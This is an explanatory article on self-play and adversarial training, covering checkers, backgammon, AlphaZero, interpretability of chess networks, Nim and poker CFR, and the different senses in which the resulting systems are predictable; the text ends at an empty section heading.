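# Self-play and adversarial training in machine learning, and how predictable the results are

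## How training against an opponent works, and what predictability means

In self-play, a machine-learning system trains with or against a current or earlier version of itself. In adversarial training, a closely related method, an opponent chooses inputs or moves that make the system fail, and the system trains on those. Arthur Samuel of IBM used self-play in the 1950s to improve a checkers program. The methods have since produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than the strongest humans, and developers now use them to train language models. Because the opponent changes along with the learner, designers do not specify in advance what the system will encounter during training, and the resulting behaviour can be hard to foresee and check. "Predictable" has several meanings in this field, and the same training can make a system more predictable in one sense and less so in another.

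### Learners and their opponents

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, which *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes as a simple loop. The learner observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that indicates how good the action was. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The reward often arrives only at the end of a long game, so training also has to work out how much each move contributed to the result.

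A learner in a game can train against a frozen opponent, whose policy stays fixed. If the only aim is to beat that opponent, the result is an adversarial policy, which may play badly against every other opponent. In the simplest form of self-play, the learner plays against its own latest version. Many developers train the two sides in turn. As *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the practice, one side's policy stays fixed while the other side adapts to it, and then they swap. Population training keeps a growing store of different policies and draws opponents from it. In StarCraft II this is called league training.

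Two of these methods don't involve games in the ordinary sense. A generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of a generator that turns random numbers into outputs such as images, and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish those outputs from real examples. Each trains on the other's mistakes. Ideally the generator's images become indistinguishable from real ones, but training can also end in mode collapse, where the output narrows to a few repeated patterns. The other method, adversarial training for classifiers, involves searching for adversarial examples and training the classifier to label them correctly. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate alteration, often invisible to a person, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer.

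### Checkers and backgammon

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than Samuel himself. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of board features. For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated Alpha as stuck and set its most important weight to zero, which was a crude way to force a change.

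Over a first series of 28 games, the program went from playing extremely poorly to being what observers called "a better-than-average player". But at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and Alpha lost five of the last seven games to Beta. Samuel judged the learning "quite erratic and none too stable". One cause was that the opponent's blunders misled the program by making positions look good. Samuel made the weights respond less strongly when a position turned out better than the program had predicted, and he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it.

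TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself. A neural network estimated the likely outcome of each position, and the program played both sides, choosing the legal move that led to the best estimate for the side to move. After each move, a training rule shifted the network's earlier estimates towards its newest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The first games were random and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a network that started with only the raw board matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, which had trained on expert games. Version 2.1, which added Neurogammon's hand-made features, more training and a short look-ahead search, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

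TD-Gammon also changed how people play backgammon. For about thirty years, experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", a risky advance of one checker. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers higher, and within a few years slotting had almost vanished from tournaments. Players could check the move with a rollout, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice. TD-Gammon itself ran these rollouts, so they were not an independent test, but tournament results also favored splitting.

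### The right difficulty, and a moving target

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that self-play had worked so well more because of the opponent than because of Tesauro's training rule. Their program didn't use that rule. It started with a network of 3,980 weights, all set to zero, made a slightly altered copy, and played the two against each other. If the copy won, the program moved the current network's weights a small step towards the copy's. The resulting player won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program.

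To isolate the opponent's effect, Pollack and Blair ran a variant in which champion and copy both played a fixed third network. Against a weak opponent, learning was fast while the chance of winning was near 50% and slowed as that chance rose. Against a strong one, learning started very slowly, since almost every game was a loss and carried little information, and it sped up only as the chance of winning approached 50%. Self-play keeps the games even without anyone having to choose opponents of suitable difficulty. When the champion itself was the opponent, learning stayed fast throughout and the final player scored higher than all the others.

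*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a similar result for a card game. With both training algorithms it tested, training against the agent's current version worked better than training against saved earlier versions in every test, by roughly one to six percentage points. The saved versions added variety but challenged the agent less.

When the opponent is also learning, the task keeps changing. Standard proofs that reinforcement learning will settle on a good policy assume a fixed environment, and the opponent is part of the environment. A move that used to win may start to lose even though the rules are the same. Storing old opponents to train against does not solve this problem. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) points out that every addition to a growing store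 changes the mix of opponents the learner faces. A better score against the latest opponent also does not prove that the learner has improved against opponents in general.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the winner of a round of rock-paper-scissors gains one point, the loser loses one, and a tie scores nothing. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also non-transitive, since paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but rock beats scissors. The moves therefore can't be ranked from worst to best.

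If a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a fifth and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a round. Always playing rock would earn that opponent 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent.

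A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Write *r*, *p* and *s* for the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. The opponent's average gain is *r* − *s* from paper, *s* − *p* from rock and *p* − *r* from scissors. These three numbers add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when *r*, *p* and *s* each equal one third. Two players who both mix the moves equally are in equilibrium, and each expects zero points a round. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is how much worse than the equilibrium value it does against the opponent's best response. The 50-30-20 policy has an exploitability of 0.3, the equal mix has 0, and always playing rock has 1.

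Suppose two learners take turns best-responding to each other's latest policy. If the first plays rock, the second switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, and so on forever. Each new policy has a 100% win rate against the one it trained against, but exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value.

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, breaks the circle by giving the learners a memory. Each player best-responds to the opponent's whole record of past moves instead of the latest one. Suppose that both open with rock, and that whenever two moves are equally good against the record, a player switches to the new one. Both then build up the same record:

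| Rounds played | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Next move | Exploitability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | paper | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | paper | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | scissors | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | rock | 0.17 |
| 12 | 4, 5, 3 | scissors | 0.08 |
| 120 | 40, 41, 39 | scissors | 0.008 |

The last column gives the exploitability of a player who picks moves at random in the same proportions as the record. It shrinks in proportion to one divided by the number of rounds. The players still cycle from rock to paper to scissors, and anyone who knows the rule can beat their next move every time, so the average policy is the one worth keeping. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Poker programs get a similar guarantee from regret minimisation, another averaging method. Neither guarantee holds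 in general for games with more than two players or games where the players share some interests.

For neural networks, a common substitute is to store past versions and draw opponents from them at random. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as version *i* meeting each of its *i* − 1 predecessors with probability 1/(*i* − 1). Hernandez and colleagues tried this on a harder version of the game, with ten rounds to a match and players who could see the last three. Training against the latest version led to cycling, in which each saved version beat the one just before it but alternated between wins and losses against the rest. Training against the full history produced versions that beat most of their predecessors. A learner that drew opponents only from the later half of its history tended to beat the versions in that half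 and lose to those just outside it.

The fix depends on how opponents are drawn from the store. Old versions have been there longest, so drawing evenly at each step still means meeting them more often over the whole run. When the experimenters corrected for this by favouring recent versions, the circling came back. They were also surprised to find that, when they compared complete sets of versions instead of single players, the set from latest-self training did better than the set from full-history training. A plausible reason is that, for most opponents, the versions from around the circle include one that can beat them, although each version alone is easy to beat. The win rates come from a single run of each method, which the experimenters describe as representative of many.

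Training against past versions also has a drawback. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that a learner that draws evenly on its past versions plays many games against much weaker opponents and learns little from them, so some developers choose old versions more often the harder they are to beat. Another remedy, the double oracle method, calculates an equilibrium over the policies found so far and adds a best response to it. In Zhang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, the method starts with rock, adds paper and then scissors, and finally calculates an equilibrium that plays all three equally often.

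### Four meanings of predictability

**Move predictability** is whether an observer can say what the system will do next. Against the equal mix, nobody can guess the next move correctly more than a third of the time, however long they watch, while the always-rock player can be predicted every time. An audit, meaning a check of a trained system by testing it or inspecting its internals, can compare forecasts with a log of actual moves. An auditor who has the network can read the probabilities directly or, if the policy never randomises, run a copy to see the move. This shows what the system does only in the situations the auditor tests, and a game like Go has far too many to test them all.

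The same equal mix has perfect **worst-case predictability**, which is whether a limit can be given on how badly the system does against any opponent. Its expected result is zero against a beginner, a champion or an opponent who knows the policy in full. Single rounds still vary, and the mix also averages zero against a player who always throws rock, whom another policy could beat. Here the two meanings of predictability conflict, because hiding the next move is what secures the expected result. In a game this small, an auditor can establish the limit with three subtractions. Larger games rarely allow that, so the practical test is to freeze the policy and train an opponent against it. The opponent's average winnings above the equilibrium value are a proven minimum for the policy's exploitability. Failing to find a weakness proves much less, since a better opponent might find one.

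**Transfer predictability** is whether behaviour seen in training carries over to new opponents, partners and settings. A learner that practises only against the 50-30-20 policy will settle on always playing paper, average 0.3 points a round, and then lose every round to somebody who plays scissors. Even the equal mix is safe only under the rules it was made for. If a win with rock becomes worth two points, an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of a third of a point a round against it. Tesauro saw a similar danger in games without dice, where a program may explore only a narrow set of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that works when it plays itself. Backgammon's dice forced TD-Gammon into a wider range of positions. With new partners, the trouble is often that the learner relies on a convention, such as driving on the left, that works only if the others follow it too.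 An auditor can hold back some opponents, partners and settings from training and test on those, but the results are evidence only about cases that resemble the ones held back.

**Run-to-run predictability** is whether repeating the training yields a system that behaves the same way. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that keeps answering the latest move ends up playing rock, paper or scissors depending on where it began and when training stopped, while the average from fictitious play comes out close to the equal mix every time. Researchers can test predictability by training again from different random starting points and comparing both the scores and the style of play, but this multiplies the computation needed. Pollack and Blair did this with their backgammon program. They trained ten more players with the settings of their first success, and only one was competitive. The settings included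 a fixed timetable for making the champion harder to replace, and closer examination of the nine failures suggested that this had happened too early. Once they tied the timetable to each run's own progress, all ten players were competitive, though none was quite as good as the original.

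## AlphaZero: what a program learns from games against itself

TD-Gammon learned to score backgammon positions by playing itself, with only a short look-ahead. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in December 2017, searches much further ahead and also trains on the results of the search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one procedure that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. It generalises AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had published earlier that year. Neither AlphaZero nor AlphaGo Zero saw any human games, unlike the original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

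### The training loop

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move. The other, called the value, estimates the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are meaningless. Training repeats four steps:

1. From the current position, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program averages the estimate into the score of every move on the path.
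2. The program picks a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations went through it, and then searches again from the new position. The same network plays both sides. Some random noise in the move probabilities at the start of each search makes the program try moves it would otherwise ignore.
3. When the game ends, the rules of the game determine the result.
4. The program adjusts the network's weights so that, for positions from these games, the value comes closer to the actual result and the move probabilities come closer to the search's choices. The updated network plays the next games.

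The fourth step minimises this loss function:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the value the network predicted, so the first term is large when the prediction was wrong. **π** is the share of simulations that went to each move, and **p** is the network's probability for each move. The second term is smallest when the two agree. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large, and the constant *c* sets the strength of this penalty.

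The loop relies on the search choosing better moves than the network does alone. Training then moves the network's first guesses towards what the search found, so the next search starts from better guesses. The rules determine the wins and losses, so the loop is not entirely circular.

AlphaGo Zero had a further safeguard, similar to Samuel's rule for Alpha and Beta. A new network took over the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played against its latest version, an arrangement that in rock-paper-scissors leads players to cycle through the same strategies.

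### Choosing which move to search

Silver and colleagues describe the rule for choosing moves within a simulation only in words: it favours moves with few visits, a high probability and a high average value. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, who built an AlphaZero-style program of their own, write it as a formula. In each position, the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest total of

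*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for it, *N*(*a*) is its number of visits, and *N* is the number of visits to all moves together. The second part is a bonus that shrinks as a move collects visits. The constant *c*, which is separate from the one in the loss function, sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that *c* is 1, that there are three legal moves, and that they have had 16 visits between them, so √*N* is 4:

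| Move | Visits | Average value | Network's probability | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 4 / 12 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.24 | 0.34 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.45 |

The next simulation goes to C, although the network gave it the lowest probability. Suppose the simulation reaches a position worth −0.35. C's average falls to −0.05 and its bonus to 0.14, for a total of 0.09, so the search goes back to A.

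If the search had stopped at the 16 visits in the table, the training target would have been 0.69 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.06 for C. Training would have raised the network's probability for A and lowered the other two. If the network had valued the position at 0.2 and the player then won, the first term of the loss would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The rule can also keep a good move out of the search altogether if the network rates it very low. Suppose the network gives a fourth move a probability of 0.001, and the search counts untried moves as having a value of 0. The search would need about 40,000 simulations before that move's bonus exceeded A's average value of 0.20.

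### Strength and style

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the training games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours. After four hours, it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, in games at one second a move. After training, it played Stockfish 100 games at one minute a move, winning 28 and drawing the other 72. The shogi version beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and the Go version beat a copy of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

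Stockfish didn't learn between games, so these results can't come from two learners adapting to each other without getting stronger overall. Its developer Tord Romstad objected to the match conditions, including the fixed time per move, the small memory and the year-old version of Stockfish. DeepMind later ran a 1,000-game match against a newer version under computer championship conditions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

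In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Conventional engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides, so one badly misjudged position can decide the evaluation of a whole line. AlphaZero averages its network's evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors therefore tend to cancel out.

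During training, AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human openings on its own. It surprised experts by often pushing pawns at the edge of the board and by giving up valuable pieces for long-term positional advantages. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called its style "alien", and the grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen compared it to the play of a superior species.

Comparing AlphaZero with a similar program gives some idea of how much depends on the particular training run. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, on the same principles. Zhou and Riis compared the two on a position for which AlphaZero's evaluations were public. AlphaZero's network gave the best move, a bishop move, a probability of 10% and gave its highest probability, 30%, to another move. Leela's network gave the bishop move the highest probability, 23%.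 After searching 64 positions, both programs rated the bishop move highest, and after more than four million they put White's chances at 73.5% and 73.1%. In this one position, the networks' first guesses differed much more than the results of their searches.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for situations where an observer can predict the outcome better than the actions that lead to it. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in the online reference work Arbital illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves in order to build a player stronger than themselves.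 They still knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed.

To separate the two kinds of forecast, the entry describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win far more often. An unexpected move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something the observer missed, so the observer should expect a worse result for Deep Blue's opponent, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

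As a program gets stronger, its moves can become harder to predict while its results become easier to forecast. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim about moves to prediction "without machine aid", which rules out running a copy of the program. It also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play and no program can surprise them by improving on it. Forecasts of results depend on the program's record against particular kinds of opponent, and that record doesn't establish how badly it could do against others. Researchers have since built opponents that reliably beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program of the AlphaZero type.

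### Human concepts in the network

An auditor who can't predict AlphaZero's moves might still learn something from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the board and its outputs. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They trained probes, simple models that predict a property of the position, such as king safety, from the activations alone. If a probe succeeds, the network must carry information about that property. They probed networks from different stages of training and also studied how AlphaZero's openings and style of play changed.

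Many human concepts could be read in this way, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game and its training didn't reward human-like play. Many of them became readable during the same period of training, around when its opening play was developing fastest.

A probe can only find concepts that the researcher has defined. It may also detect information that the network contains but doesn't use to choose moves. So an auditor couldn't use a successful probe for king safety to predict whether the program will protect its king in the next game.

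### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines it had rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. The method assumes that concepts correspond to such directions, so it may miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated form.

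Two filters removed more than 98% of these candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept only concepts that the activations from AlphaZero's games could express better than the activations from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the remainder.

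The researchers also checked that such directions can affect play. They used puzzles with known solutions on standard chess themes. When they strengthened a theme's direction inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. Unlike a probe, this shows that the network uses the information.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

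In one puzzle, AlphaZero's line was to attack a knight with a bishop, provoking a pawn advance, and then retreat the bishop on the next move. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. The detour matters several moves later, in a line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The pawn advance exposes Black's king, so White stands better after a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

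The study was small, with each player seeing only 12 to 16 puzzles in each phase, so the rise from 38% to 44% amounts to one extra puzzle. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. On one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

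Even if the gains are real, the people best placed to understand AlphaZero's play still chose different moves from it on about half of the puzzles after studying the concept involved. An auditor could use the method to find themes in a program's play, but not to predict individual moves reliably.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Neither method shows how the network arrives at a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network considers future moves or relies only on rules of thumb about the current position. They switched off the tree search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. Without search, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. They studied a version trained to imitate the search results of an earlier network, which is close to AlphaZero's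 training but not identical.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which let the researchers test individual squares using activation patching. They took a puzzle and changed the position slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on both versions, copied the activations for one square from the changed version into the original, and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell.

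If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move will land should already matter. (The researchers call this the third move because they count the opponent's reply as the second.) Patching that square in the tenth of 15 layers had an average effect large enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, would have reduced it only to about 37%.

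The researchers also found an attention head (a part of the network that passes information between squares) that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that kind, was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

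Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead in the positions tested. But Jenner and colleagues selected those 22,500 puzzles from an initial 900,000 because a weaker network failed them and Leela solved them. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives, and they don't fully explain the calculation. The selection also left out positions where the network chooses the wrong move, which would interest an auditor most.

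Two later papers continue this work. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) analyses the same network, in a version that Jenner and colleagues had adapted to see only the current board, which makes altered positions easier to construct. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles that the network "forgets", where the correct move still has some probability but is no longer the final choice. It repeats the look-ahead tests on these puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that the network's learned priors, its general preferences about moves, override look-ahead.

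If that is right, an auditor could identify a look-ahead mechanism and still predict the wrong move. The auditor would also have to know when the network uses the mechanism's output, and none of these methods can yet determine that for a new position. They also examine only the network, and the program's tree search can select a different move from the one the network favors.

Search usually improves on the network's choice of move, but Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish where it didn't. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela's network rated a different first move higher, and the search didn't find the mate even after examining more than a million positions. A conventional alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost at once.

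### Nim, a simple game that the loop does not learn

In Nim, unlike in chess, an auditor can check every move against an answer key. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the winning moves by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise there is a move that makes every count even, and that move wins.

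For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The first column has one 1, the two middle columns have two each, and the last has five. The only winning first move is to take the entire heap of nine, which removes a 1 from the first and last columns and makes every column even.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on this game and on versions with six and seven heaps, which add heaps of 11 and 13. They compared the network's outputs with the known solution. With five heaps, the value output distinguished winning positions from losing ones with about 90% accuracy after 500 rounds of training. With six heaps the accuracy was just above 60%, and with seven it stayed near 50%, no better than chance. The network's top-ranked move in seven-heap Nim was also almost no better than a random choice.

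The difficulty is parity, or whether a count is odd or even. Changing one digit can turn a won position into a lost one, so seeing only part of the board gives no information about who is winning. In chess or Go, a player who can see most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess. A network can improve such guesses step by step, but with parity it may have no partly right answer to start from.

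Self-play makes this harder. The program labels every position the winner faced as good and every position the loser faced as bad. Early in training both sides play almost at random, so many labels are wrong. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier work, in which a modest share of wrong labels left a network trained on parity doing no better than guessing. The network then can't guide the search, and the search is reliable only near the end of the game, so neither improves the other.

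The program's own measures of progress partly hid the problem. The networks fitted their training targets increasingly well, and the seven-heap program's rating against its earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds before levelling off. A designer who didn't know the solution to Nim might have concluded that the program had learned a fair amount of the game.

Zhou and Riis describe this gap by distinguishing a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position that can arise. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. A program can become a champion by memorising the right opening move, without learning to handle the other positions. Zhou and Riis also built a chess endgame in which the pawn moves work like a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave a losing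 move a probability of 50% and the winning move 21%, though the search corrected this after examining a few positions.

The experiments were smaller than DeepMind's, with 50 to 100 simulations per move instead of 800 and a modest network that read the board as a sequence. Changing the settings helped little, and adding layers often made training unstable. Specially constructed networks can compute parity perfectly, so the difficulty is in learning the rule. The program might still learn seven-heap Nim with a different network or much more computation. But the game has only 645,120 positions, few enough for an ordinary computer to store the right answer for each, and a short calculation by hand finds the winning move.

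## Poker: when self-play comes with a guarantee

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a player who always acts the same way with the same cards soon reveals them, so a strong poker policy has to randomise. In chess, Go and Nim, both players see the whole position, so a player gives nothing away by always making the same best move. Researchers have proved that the policies produced by one self-play method approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and they have calculated how close the method came in one form of poker.

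### Why bluffing has to be random

A game much smaller than poker shows the problem. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and Bob doesn't see it. She can bet another chip or check, which means betting nothing. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip. Unless Bob folds, the card decides who takes the pot. Ann always bets with a winning card, so her only decision is how often to bluff with a losing one.

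If Ann never bluffs, Bob folds whenever she bets. She gains one chip with a winning card and loses one with a losing card, for an average of zero. If she always bluffs, Bob always calls, and she wins or loses two chips, which also averages zero. But if she bluffs with a third of her losing cards, she comes out ahead. Her average is ½ × 1 + ½ × (⅓ − ⅔) = ⅓ of a chip if Bob always folds to a bet, and ½ × 2 − ½ × (⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 1) = ⅓ if he always calls. Nothing Bob does can change this average, provided he can't tell which bets are bluffs. A fixed pattern, such as bluffing with every third losing card, would fail as soon as he noticed it.

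Whether Ann's bluff pays depends on how she would have played a winning card. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the value of a decision in such games depends partly on what the player would have done in other circumstances. AlphaZero's search gives each position a single value, so it can't be carried over to poker unchanged.

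### Regret and the next policy

The method is called counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. An option's regret is how much more it would have earned than the player's policy did, added up over all rounds so far. A positive regret means the player would have done better by choosing that option every time. In the next round, the program chooses only among options with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no regret is positive, it chooses among all options with equal probability.

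Suppose that raising, calling and folding have regrets of 4, 2 and −1. The positive regrets add up to 6, so the program raises with probability 2/3, calls with probability 1/3 and never folds. Suppose that in the next round raising would lose 3 chips, calling would win 3 and folding would earn 0. The policy earns 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 3 = −1 chips on average. Raising did 2 chips worse than that, calling 4 better and folding 1 better, so the regrets become 2, 6 and 0. The next policy raises with probability 1/4 and calls with probability 3/4.

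With this rule, total regret grows no faster than a constant times the square root of the number of rounds, even if the opponent keeps adapting. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and playing four times as many rounds halves its upper bound.

A hand of poker can be played according to far too many complete plans to keep a regret for each. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) instead kept separate regrets for every information set, meaning everything a player can know at one point in the game: their own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far. Each regret is weighted by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to that point, as if the player had been trying to get there, which is why it is called "counterfactual". They proved that keeping these separate regrets low also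 keeps the regret for the whole game low.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose two such learners play each other for many rounds of a zero-sum game. The first earns an average of *u* per round, so the second earns −*u*. Their average regrets are *a* and *b*.

1. No fixed policy would have earned the first player more than *u* + *a* against the second player's choices. That is also the most any policy can earn against the second player's average policy.
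2. By the same reasoning, nobody can earn more than −*u* + *b* against the first player's average policy. That policy therefore earns at least *u* − *b* against any opponent.
3. If both play their average policies, the first player earns at least *u* − *b* and could get at most *u* + *a* by switching. The gain from switching is at most *a* + *b*, and the same holds for the second player.

If both players' average regrets are 0.01 chips a round and both play their average policies, neither can gain more than 0.02 chips a round by switching to another policy. As in rock-paper-scissors, this guarantee doesn't cover the latest policies, which may still cycle.

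### A limit on losses in limit hold'em

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" heads-up limit hold’em, a form of poker that people play competitively. Heads-up means two players, and limit means the rules fix the size of each bet. A weak solution is a policy that secures the best guaranteed result from the start of the game.

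The team used a faster variant called CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin had discovered as a hobbyist. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after each round, updates the two players in turn and gives later policies more weight in the average. Under the original rule, an option with a regret of −100 has to gain back 100 before the program tries it again. With CFR+, the program tries the option again as soon as it does better than the current policy. Tammelin's first report, *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), found that CFR+ converged more than ten times as fast as CFR.

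*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that the resulting program, Cepheus, took more than 900 years of processor time to compute and that its policy fills 11 terabytes. The game has about 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough for a computer to calculate an exact best response to the finished policy. Course slides from Swarthmore College put the exploitability of Cepheus below one thousandth of a big blind per game. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.) Even after a lifetime of games against a perfect opponent, Cepheus would have a 5% chance of being ahead.

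Cepheus is the clearest case of self-play making the worst-case result predictable, without anyone having to guess which opponents to test. Even an opponent who has studied all 11 terabytes of Cepheus can't tell when it is bluffing without seeing its cards.

Beating strong players doesn't provide such a limit. An earlier program, Polaris, beat professionals at the same game in 2008. According to the Swarthmore College slides, a perfect opponent could win roughly a quarter of a big bet (the larger of the two fixed bet sizes) per game from Polaris.

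### No-limit programs against a simple search

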